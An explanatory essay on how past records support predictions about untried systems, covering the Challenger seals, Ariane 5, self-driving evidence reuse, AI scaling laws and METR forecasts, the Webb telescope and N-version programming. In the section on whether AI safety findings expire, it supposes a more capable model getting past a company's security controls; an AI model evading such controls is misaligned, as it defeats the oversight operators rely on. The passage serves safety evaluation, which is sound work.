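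A statistical criterion can sometimes help to choose between classes. A University of Kent blog post describes legal scholar Edward Cheng's 2009 proposal for courts, which uses Akaike's information criterion. The criterion gives each way of classifying the cases a score of 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of rates to estimate and L is how probable those rates make the observed results. Lower scores are better, so an extra class has to improve the fit enough to justify an extra rate. For seal damage, one rate for all 24 flights scores 31.0, and separate rates for launches above and below 61°F score 24.5. The criterion therefore favours treating cold launches separately, although the 61°F boundary was chosen by people who had seen the data. For lost shuttles, a single class scores 2 and separate classes score 4, because none of these flights lost a shuttle and a rate of zero fits perfectly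 either way. Whether the criterion favours separating the cold launches therefore depends on whether we count seal damage or lost shuttles.

Some engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, wanted to stay within the temperature range of past launches. The company first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). The Presidential Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know about this advice or the recent history of seal problems.

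Every flight until then had been consistent with two statements, that the booster joints hold and that they hold at 51°F and above but fail in colder weather. The second looks rather like "grue", since it matches the first in every observed case and differs in the next one. It is also the less entrenched of the two, but it was closer to the truth on the day. The commission concluded that the joint's faulty design made it too sensitive to several factors, including temperature. Engineers could take the second statement seriously because they knew that rubber stiffens in the cold, which nobody could have learned from the number of successful flights.

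### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figure came from working engineers and the lower from NASA managers. He pointed out that at the lower rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successes did little to help decide between these estimates. If the true chance of losing a shuttle on each flight was 1 in 100, the probability of 24 successes in a row was 79%, and if it was 1 in 100,000, nearly 100%. The loss of the 25th flight was much more informative, because it was 1,000 times more probable if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

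NASA officials rejected the comparison with other solid-fuel rockets because those had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also appealed to the historical success of crewed missions, which meant they were choosing a different class of past cases. But the earlier Mercury, Gemini and Apollo astronauts had all launched on liquid-fuel rockets, so those missions' success was no evidence about solid-fuel boosters.

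Two systems can also look alike but differ in the part that matters. Thiokol based the space shuttle's booster on the Titan III, which the Presidential Commission called one of the most reliable solid rockets ever produced. In the Titan, tightly fitting insulation protected each joint, so the O-ring was not meant to take the main force of the hot gas. Thiokol's design relied on the O-rings to take that force, with only a layer of putty in front of them. The shuttle's joint was also longer and bent more easily under pressure. Grouping the shuttle's booster with the Titan was reasonable for many purposes, but hardly for predicting whether its seals would hold.

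### Why surviving damage was not a safety margin

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second mission, in November 1981, inspectors found for the first time that a ring had partly burned away in flight. As the damage recurred, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

On one flight in 1985, the gas eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of its full radius. Officials therefore claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman thought this misused the term. Engineers might design a bridge to carry three times its expected load to allow for unexpected loads and weak materials. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam was not supposed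 to crack.

A margin is the distance between the worst that can happen and the point of failure, but the officials had measured it from the erosion on one flight. Erosion differed from joint to joint and from flight to flight, and nobody knew why, so they had no reason to think that a third of the radius was near the maximum. They had a formula for predicting erosion, but it was fitted to data without an understanding of the process. Some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve, so erosion could be double the prediction even before accounting for uncertainty in the formula's other quantities.

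Feynman compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little evidence that the next is safe. The analogy is slightly unfair to the officials, because a player knows there is a bullet in the gun, whereas a successful flight with damaged seals is some evidence that damage of that size is survivable. But the damage is also evidence that the designers were wrong about how the joint works, which weakens every prediction that relied on the design. Shuttle flights had also shown the troubles and near failures that Feynman said would appear after a reasonable number of trials if the real risk were high.

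Feynman found the same habit in the certification of the shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some of the engines' blades cracked, and NASA eventually counted only a complete break as a failure. By that definition no engine had failed, although about two-thirds of the blade sets run beyond a certain time had cracks. NASA argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman accepted that this might be true but asked how anyone knew that a crack could never grow into a break during a single mission.

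### Whether AI extinction has a reference class

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three possible sources for such an estimate: the record of similar events, a theory of how the event would happen, and forecasters' personal judgement. They object to the first on the grounds that no usable reference class exists.

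People have suggested several reference classes for human extinction from AI, including extinctions of animal species, the transformation of societies by the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that no event has a single correct class. In their view, past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin, accident records are good enough for car insurers, and records are less reliable for political events. They consider past cases a much poorer guide to AI extinction than to any of these.

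The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his forecasting tournaments, is more optimistic about forecasting unusual events. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but he pointed out that forecasters could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even such events are much less unusual than extinction by AI.

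One could also answer Narayanan and Kapoor with Hájek's argument. If every informative kind of probability depends on a choice of reference class, the lack of a uniquely correct class can't by itself disqualify an estimate. Otherwise, nobody could estimate the risk of a shuttle launch either. NASA's managers had insisted that the shuttle was too different from other solid-fuel rockets for those rockets' record to apply, but that record was a far better guide to the shuttle's risk than the managers' own figure.

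This reply shows that uniqueness alone doesn't rule out a probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. The record of solid-fuel rockets contained 121 failures, and the shuttle's boosters worked on the same principles. No proposed class for AI extinction contains a case of people losing control of a system more capable than themselves. Forecasters can average over several poor classes, but the result depends on which ones they include and how they weight them.

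It would also be hard to find out whose estimates were good. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI specialists gave a median of 3%. Human survival to 2100 would favour the lower figure by only 1.03 to 1. The superforecasters' records are a reason to listen to them only if this question belongs in the same class as the questions they have answered well, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

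Their argument does not imply that the risk is small. If no record supports an estimate of 3%, none supports one in a million either, and a government that ignores the risk is treating it as low without evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. That is sensible for cheap precautions, such as better security at AI companies, but it doesn't settle whether governments should adopt expensive ones, such as a halt to training larger models, which may be worthwhile only if the risk is high enough.

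## Carrying a record over to changed conditions

NASA had never launched a shuttle at 36°F, and this was easy to see from the temperature. Conditions can also go beyond past experience without anyone noticing, because nobody knows which condition matters. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in this way.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The faulty software had worked on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4. The sequence of events below comes from the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

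1. The rocket carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one of them a backup. Their software included a routine for aligning each unit before launch. The routine had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.
2. The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which has no room for anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4, and the number grew too large.
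3. The conversion error shut down the unit's processor. The designers had specified this response because they were thinking of random hardware faults, which a backup can deal with.
4. The backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier, because it was running the same software on the same flight.
5. The failed unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. It swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

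The routine kept running after lift-off because of a requirement from earlier Ariane rockets. It let engineers restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more to realign the units. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and did not need it. The board presumed that the developers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

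Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might cause it, protected four, and left three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. The variable that later caused the failure did stay small on Ariane 4's flight path. The safety margin came from that flight path rather than the software, so it disappeared when engineers reused the software on a faster rocket.

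Another thousand Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, since the number would have stayed below the limit on all of them. By the test Jackson proposed for emeralds, Ariane 4's successes gave no reason to expect success on Ariane 5, because the same software would have failed on Ariane 5's flight path.

The developers could have found this out in ground tests. They tested the units rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the specification. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with software models, partly because they considered the real ones fully qualified already. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. According to *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the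 findings, the tests were not representative enough. The agency promised to simulate real trajectories on the units' electronics.

### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a change in the mix of situations a system meets, from testing to use. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early example from computing. In a handwriting-recognition competition, the US standards institute NIST supplied training samples written by census workers, then tested the programs on samples written by high-school students. Programs that had misread fewer than 1% of the census workers' samples held back from training did much worse on the students' writing.

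The computer scientist Yann LeCun later rearranged the samples so that the training set and the test set each included both census workers and students, with no writer in both sets. A program's test score then became a reasonable prediction of how well it would read the handwriting of other census workers and students, but it was still little evidence of how well it would read doctors' prescriptions.

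### What two settings must share

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out conditions under which an experimental result from one population applies to another, a property they call *transportability*. They note that researchers usually list "threats", the things that could go wrong when applying a result elsewhere, and rarely state the assumptions that would justify the transfer. Researchers who list threats look prudent and avoid the criticism that stating an assumption invites.

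In Pearl and Bareinboim's example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), added up over all values of z.

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for probabilities in New York. The notation do(x) means that the experimenters decide who gets the treatment, instead of observing people who chose it. In words, the researchers take the result for each age group from Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population. With invented figures:

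| Age group | Recovery rate in the Los Angeles trial | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 50 and over | 30% | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All ages | 50% | | 40% (predicted) |

The researchers can predict a 40% recovery rate in New York without treating anyone there. The two cities may differ in their mix of ages, but people of a given age must respond to treatment the same way in both.

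The researchers cannot tell from the data alone whether the two cities share a mechanism. Suppose they recorded language skills instead of age, and the cities differ in those skills. If the cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If the skills differ because the ages do, the researchers may have to adjust the result. Both explanations can fit the same records, so the researchers have to know *why* the cities differ. Norton calls this kind of knowledge a background fact. If the researchers have no reason to think that the cities share any mechanism, they can't carry anything over.

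The formula also needs a result for every value of z that occurs in the new setting. For Ariane 5, z would be horizontal speed. The mechanism was the same on both rockets, since the software would also have failed on Ariane 4 at Ariane 5's speeds. But Ariane 4's record contained no results at those speeds, so engineers had none to reweight. A ground test would have supplied the missing results.

A record of results may lack the detail needed to apply it to new conditions. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider software that decides whether to intervene in a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. The software can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If a log counts failures without distinguishing the two kinds, even a deliberately cautious use of it can make the software look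 more reliable than it is. Similarly, developers can't adjust a car's record for a rainier city if nobody noted when it was raining.

### What a winter of safe driving says about summer

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to count part of a self-driving car's old record when the car moves to new conditions. Developers often count either all of that record or none of it. In the paper's example, a car has driven in a city in autumn and winter, and the developers want to claim that it will be safe there in spring and summer. The paper divides driving into *scenarios*, short episodes of traffic that the car either handles or fails.

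Before looking at the car's record, the assessor holds these beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is also an 80% chance that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter. The assessor bases this on the share of scenarios with difficult conditions, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer.

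The researchers want to support a weaker claim, that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. They use conservative Bayesian inference to find the lowest confidence in this claim that is compatible with the beliefs and the record.

Suppose the car has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 with no winter record, and about 0.899 if the car has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. By their estimate, those 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

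Confidence levels off because winter driving is evidence about summer only if summer is no worse, and the assessor sees a 10% chance that it is worse. In the worst case, that whole 10% is the probability that the car never fails in winter but fails in slightly more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Such a car would get through any number of winter scenarios, so no amount of failure-free winter driving can make this possibility less likely.

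The assessor starts with 80% on a safe car and 20% on other possibilities. At best, a huge winter record eliminates all of the 20% except the 10% doubt. The 200 summer scenarios then multiply the weight of that doubt by 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82, which leaves 8.2%. So the guaranteed confidence can't exceed 80 / (80 + 8.2), or about 0.91, however long the car drives in winter. To raise that limit, the developers need more summer driving or better reasons to think that summer is no worse.

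The published figures look too high for the stated beliefs. Without a winter record, the guaranteed confidence is at most 0.83. The beliefs also allow a 10% chance that the car is hopeless in winter but safe in summer, and a clean winter record would count against that possibility. Allowing for this, the guaranteed confidence after 1,000 winter scenarios is at most 0.85. An assessor could add a belief that rules out such an odd car, but the example does not include one.

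The 90% belief is also open to question, because fewer difficult scenarios make summer safer only if the car handles each type as well as before and the list of difficult types is complete. Low evening sun or crowds of cyclists might cause failures that no winter scenario would have revealed.

### Predicting larger AI models from smaller ones

Developers of AI models change the system itself as well as its surroundings. Because a large model is expensive to train, they usually train small ones first and extrapolate. Their most successful predictions concern *loss*, which for a language model is roughly how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Loss tends to follow a *scaling law*, commonly written as

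loss = ε + ζ/pᶥ + η/dᵏ,

where p is the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and d is the amount of training data. Researchers fit the other quantities to the results of small models. The loss falls towards ε as the model and its training data grow, but never below it.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted this law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million, about eight times as many as the largest. The prediction was accurate only when they tuned the training settings carefully. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see any law. With 64 they could see one but not extrapolate it well, and with 256 the extrapolation was accurate.

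Extrapolating much further than about tenfold was less successful. When the researchers fitted the law to several independent sets of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values for ε, which eventually dominates the prediction as models grow.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss may not predict what the model can do. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The pattern could also depend on the test setup. On one set of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

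Predicting which of two options will do better is easier than predicting how well either will do. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text. They used models with 150 million parameters to predict which collection in each pair would produce the better model with a billion parameters. The predictions were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods based on scaling laws did no better for the same amount of computation.

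A billion parameters is small by current standards, and the models in that study had much the same design at every size. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well predictions hold across several thousand models from many developers. For each amount of training computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted these limits to models from one period and checked them against models from the next.

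On four of the six tasks, the share of newer models that stayed within the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models repeatedly exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues compared only models in the same range of training computation, so these results are evidence about newer models, not larger ones.

### A trend that went faster than predicted

Forecasters can also extrapolate from one leading model to the next. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon of leading models was doubling every 207 days.

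Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later, in November. If the trend had continued, a leading model released then would have had a time horizon of

60 × 2^(273/207) ≈ 150 minutes.

In its January 2026 results, METR measured 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The forecast was less than half the measured value and just below the interval.

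METR changed its set of tasks between estimating the trend and publishing that measurement, so some of the gap may come from the new tasks. In March 2026 it also corrected its figures for recent models, reducing them by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower the measurement to 256 minutes and put the forecast just inside the interval. The forecast would still be much too low, which is dangerous for anyone who had planned safety precautions around it.

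A trend can also speed up or slow down when developers change their methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also extrapolates the capabilities of leading models, notes that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a *reasoning model*, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Earlier results came from a different kind of model, so extending their trend meant assuming that the new method would produce progress at the same rate.

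### Whether findings about AI models expire

Some people who work on AI safety draw a stronger conclusion, that safety findings about AI models go out of date. They point out that induction works best on things that change slowly. Swans do not evolve noticeably while people record their color, and the solar system barely changes from one sunrise to the next.

Most research on AI safety is also inductive. Researchers study a model, reach a conclusion about its safety, and extend that conclusion to other inputs, later dates and new uses. But developers keep changing the models. It is as if swans were turning into a different species while researchers were still observing them, so that "all swans are white" no longer described one kind of bird. Any conclusion would then hold only for a limited time, and that time would become hard to estimate if AI systems took over more of the work of changing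 AI systems.

The argument identifies a real difficulty, but a record can also stop being a good guide to a system's performance when the system stays the same. Ariane 5 used practically the same guidance software as Ariane 4. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 unaltered language models on 12 collections of dated material, such as news, patents and medical papers. The older the material in a test, the worse the test predicted the same model's performance on later material. On a benchmark of coding problems, the error in predicting a month's score more than doubled when the researchers used results from twelve months earlier instead of one month earlier.

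A finding may also hold despite large changes in the thing studied. A new strain of influenza can make last year's vaccine less effective, because the vaccine depends on a part of the virus that changes quickly. Soap still works on the new strain, because every strain has the same kind of fatty outer layer.

Some findings in AI research have carried over to other models. On four tasks, the limits that Zhang and colleagues fitted to one group of models held for the next group. Lourie, Cho and colleagues used models of up to 134 million parameters to compare two positions for the layers that stabilise a language model's internal signals, a question the field had taken almost three years to settle. They reached the same answer as developers of much larger models.

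This second case is weaker than it looks because the researchers already knew the accepted answer. One fit to their results also predicted that the other position would win at sizes beyond those they tested.

More importantly, these findings concern test scores and model design, and none of them shows that a conclusion about *safety* carried over. Many reassuring safety results may depend on what a model cannot do. Suppose researchers find that a model never gets past a company's security controls. If it fails because it lacks the skill, the finding resembles Ariane 4's safe flights, which depended on low horizontal speed. A more capable successor could get past the controls even if its developers changed nothing else. The finding is more likely to last if it depends on something the developers can check and keep the same in the next model.

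Researchers can measure how long a finding holds by repeating old safety tests on each new model and recording which results change. If a result has held for ten generations of models, that is some evidence that it will hold for the eleventh, provided the next change resembles the earlier ones. Researchers can also retest the eleventh model before relying on it. This is harder when a new ability makes the old tests irrelevant, especially at the first critical try, when a model first becomes able to cause an irrecoverable catastrophe. The earlier models' record would then have the same gap as Ariane 4's, because none of those models could have caused such a catastrophe.

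## Predicting an untried system from tested laws and parts

Even when a system has never run, engineers usually have test results for its parts and for the physical laws those parts obey. They can test a valve or a motor many times, work out how it should behave in the new conditions, and then calculate how the whole assembly should behave. This is the main way to make a justified prediction about an untried system. The laws supply the background facts that connect the tested cases to the new one.

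### Multiplying the parts

If a system works only when every one of its n parts works, the simplest calculation is the *product rule*:

P(all parts work) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where p₁ is the chance that the first part works, and so on. The rule holds if the parts fail *independently*, which means that learning whether one part worked would not change the odds for the others. If every part has the same chance p, the answer is pⁿ.

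The James Webb Space Telescope, a $10 billion observatory launched in December 2021, depended on a long chain of such parts. It was too big for its rocket, so it travelled folded up and opened in space, beyond the reach of any repair crew. Kalia, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms*, count 344 *single points of failure*, items whose failure would probably have meant losing the telescope. NASA's own description of the mission has "over 300". For 344 equally reliable items, the product rule gives these results:

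| Chance that each item works | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3% |
| 0.999 | 71% |
| 0.9999 | 97% |
| 0.99999 | 99.7% |

A part that fails once in 1,000 uses sounds dependable, but a telescope with 344 of them would fail nearly three times in ten.

The real items differed in reliability, which engineers had to estimate. The telescope had 178 release devices, 107 of them on the sunshield, a folded screen the size of a tennis court. In each sunshield device, an electric current broke a fuse wire, which freed a spring, opened a nut and released a pin. By the 3/n bound, engineers would have needed about 30,000 firings without a failure to show that such a device works 9,999 times in 10,000.

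They used physics instead. Kalia and colleagues describe a computer simulation that varied the current and the wire's thickness and gave a 0.9996 probability that a device would fire. The supplier had claimed a considerably higher probability.

A second analysis dealt with manufacturing mistakes. A defect reaches space only if a worker introduces it and every later inspection misses it. In a made-up example, a worker makes a certain mistake once in 100 devices and each of two inspections misses it one time in ten, so one device in 10,000 flies with the defect. From the factory's records and conservative assumptions, the team calculated that each device had a 0.9994 to 0.9996 chance of working, depending on its type. By the product rule, the chance that all 178 would work was between 90% and 93%.

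### Parts that fail together

The inspection example assumes the two inspectors miss defects independently. If a bracket hides the defect from both of them, the second will miss whatever the first missed, and one device in 1,000 will fly with the defect. Engineers call the failure of several parts or safeguards from a single cause a *common-cause failure*.

Suppose a system has 344 parts that must all work, and each works 999 times in 1,000. The product rule, which assumes that failures are independent, gives a 71% chance that all of them work. Dependence between failures could lower that chance only to 1 − 344 × 0.001, or about 66%. It could raise the chance to as much as 99.9%, because failures that always occur together spoil fewer missions than the same number of failures spread over many.

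The greater danger for a chain is a shared cause of failure that the figures for the individual parts leave out. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody has cleaned all the valves with a solvent that ruins them. The system's chance of success is then at most 95%, even if undamaged valves never fail in tests.

Backups are less effective when their failures are dependent. Two units that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if the same conditions defeat both. Ariane 5's two identical guidance units failed for the same reason.

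Running several copies of one program doesn't protect a system from programming mistakes, because every copy contains the same mistakes. In *N-version programming*, separate programmers each write a version from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Advocates of the method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

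*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and checked their answers against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

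Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. Given their individual failure rates, we would expect about 126 such cases if the programs failed independently. We would also expect less than one case in the whole million in which three or more failed together, but there were 704, including two in which eight programs failed.

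The published counts also allow an estimate of how much voting would have helped. Suppose we pick three of the 27 programs at random and treat the vote as wrong whenever at least two of them are wrong:

| System | Average failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Three programs voting, if failures were independent | 1.1 |
| Three programs voting, with the failures that occurred | 37 |

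So voting would have made the system about 19 times more reliable, which is useful, but independence promised an improvement of about 640 times.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. Some students had to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. More than one remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. The shared faults the researchers examined all involved students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Programmers may make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, or shared faults may remain because testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

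The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so the factor of ten between 126 and 1,255 need not apply elsewhere. Programs also did not fail independently in later experiments by other researchers, according to Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991).

Butler and Finelli also calculated how much depends on the assumption. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million, and the system receives one input a second. If they fail independently, the chance that two fail together during a one-hour flight is about one in 90 million. Without independence, it could be anything from zero to about one in 200. (Butler and Finelli give a looser upper limit of about one in 100.)

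Testing can't show which figure is right. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about 300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a hundred-year test would probably include no joint failures.

Shape of Code notes that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made programs cheap to write. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to measure how often such programs fail together before relying on a vote, especially if one model wrote them all.

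### Webb and Mars Observer

*One Shot to Do the Impossible*, by Northrop Grumman, the company that built the James Webb Space Telescope, explains that no facility was large enough to test the whole observatory under the conditions it would meet in space. Engineers tested pieces of it and relied on calculation for the rest.

Some of the mistakes found on the ground were unrelated to how often a fuse wire breaks. In 2018 a review board reported that engineers had damaged propulsion valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent, that dozens of screws had come loose from the sunshield in a vibration test, and that faulty wiring had sent too much voltage into some of the instruments that convert signals. According to Kalia and colleagues, human errors added $600 million and 18 months to the programme. A release device also failed in testing in late 2019, and the supplier redesigned it.

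From 2019 the team looked systematically for causes that could affect several parts at once and for problems where parts met. They inspected about 600 points at the launch site. Kalia and colleagues warn that reliability calculations don't fully account for shared causes, tight clearances, workmanship, or interactions between hardware and software.

All the release devices worked, and the telescope opened as planned. The team dealt with small problems on the way, such as motors running warmer than expected, according to National Geographic's *Relief as NASA's most powerful space telescope finishes risky unfolding*. Kalia and colleagues credit their inspection programme with much of the success. They may be right, but the success is weak evidence about how reliable the parts were. It would be only 1.4 times as probable with a 0.9999 chance of each of the 344 items working as with a 0.999 chance.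 With a 0.998 chance for each item, the telescope would still have had about a 50% chance of opening.

Mars Observer was also the only one of its kind. NASA launched it in September 1992 and planned to put it into orbit around Mars on 24 August 1993. Three days before that, the spacecraft was due to fire small explosive charges to open valves that would let high-pressure helium into its propellant tanks. Nobody had tested whether the amplifier tubes in its radio transmitter could withstand the shock, so the spacecraft turned the transmitter off first. Controllers expected a silence of 14 minutes, but they never regained contact.

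Investigators had no wreckage and no signal, so they had to work by elimination. NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes about 60 possible failures. The board ruled out those that were unrelated to the events of those 14 minutes and those that would not have silenced the spacecraft permanently. It judged that the most probable cause was a leak of oxidiser, the chemical that burns the fuel.

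The oxidiser and the fuel ignite on contact. Two valves in a row, from different manufacturers, separated the oxidiser from the helium pipes. Tests after the loss found that valves of the same types let through a surprising amount of oxidiser. Even if neither valve was faulty, one to two grams could have passed through both during the eleven-month flight and condensed in the coldest pipes. The helium would then have swept this oxidiser into the fuel line.

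The board estimated that burning fuel with just 20 milligrams of oxidiser could heat a centimetre of the titanium pipe by 500°C, enough to remove nearly all its strength. Helium escaping from a burst pipe would have sent the spacecraft into a spin.

The board regarded this explanation as supported but not proven. Most of its experiments on mixing the two chemicals produced no surge of pressure, although one with four grams of oxidiser bulged the steel tubing. A separate investigation, described in JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, came to the same general conclusions and also left several possible causes open. (JPL is the NASA laboratory that managed the mission.)

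The engineers chose those two chemicals because they ignite on contact, so if the board was right, ignorance of chemistry did not cause the loss. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, the original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. In February 1992 managers postponed this until the spacecraft neared Mars, because other spacecraft had had problems after pressurising early. The board suspected that the valves, intended for five days close to Earth, leaked during the eleven-month journey to a much colder place.

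This could have happened without any part failing. The leak might have been harmless after five days, and the postponement was a sensible response to a known danger. Using the two valves' reliabilities to calculate the chance that both would break would not have measured this risk. Using two manufacturers would not have helped either, since both valves spent the same eleven months in the cold.

Ground tests did not cover the combination. NASA's board found that the builders had no procedure for checking that the pressurisation system was clean and working properly after assembly. They had adapted Mars Observer from satellites designed for Earth orbit, and the board thought that "too much reliance was placed on the heritage" of that hardware. It found no direct link between such general weaknesses and the loss, but the change from five days to eleven months did put the hardware in conditions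 that its past use had not covered.

Two missions are far too few to establish that Webb succeeded because its engineers looked harder for interactions. By the Webb team's own figures, the release devices alone had a 7% to 10% chance of losing the telescope, so the same preparations could have ended in failure. The safer lesson is that the calculation covers only the failures somebody thought to include.

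### Models of a system that has no duplicate

Webb's engineers could at least test copies of each part. Geologists predicting where polluted groundwater will be in a thousand years can't build a second aquifer or take the real one apart without changing it. They drill holes, measure the rock, and put the measurements into a computer model based on the physics of flow.

In 1994, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette and the geologist Kenneth Belitz argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify such models. One of their main targets was work on a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where scientists and officials described models as "verified" or "validated".

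Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, every component has been established separately and is known to be correct. A model of an aquifer is open because some of its inputs are always missing or approximate. Geologists measure how easily water passes through rock at only a few points, often in small samples, but the model needs a value for every block of ground, and a block may be kilometres across.

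When the model's output disagrees with an observation, something is wrong, but the scientists may not be able to tell which assumption is at fault. Even if the output agrees, the assumptions may still be wrong, because a model with different assumptions could have produced the same output, or two mistakes may have cancelled each other out.

Treating agreement as proof is a logical fallacy. In the paper's example, an author promises to stay home and revise an article if it rains. A friend finds the author working at home and concludes that it must be raining. But the author may have decided to work even though it is sunny.

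Modellers also usually adjust, or *calibrate*, their inputs until the output matches past measurements. As a safeguard, they often calibrate with half the data and check the model against the other half. Oreskes and colleagues reply that the model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modellers adjust the inputs again. The second half has then also been used for calibration, so the final match is much weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

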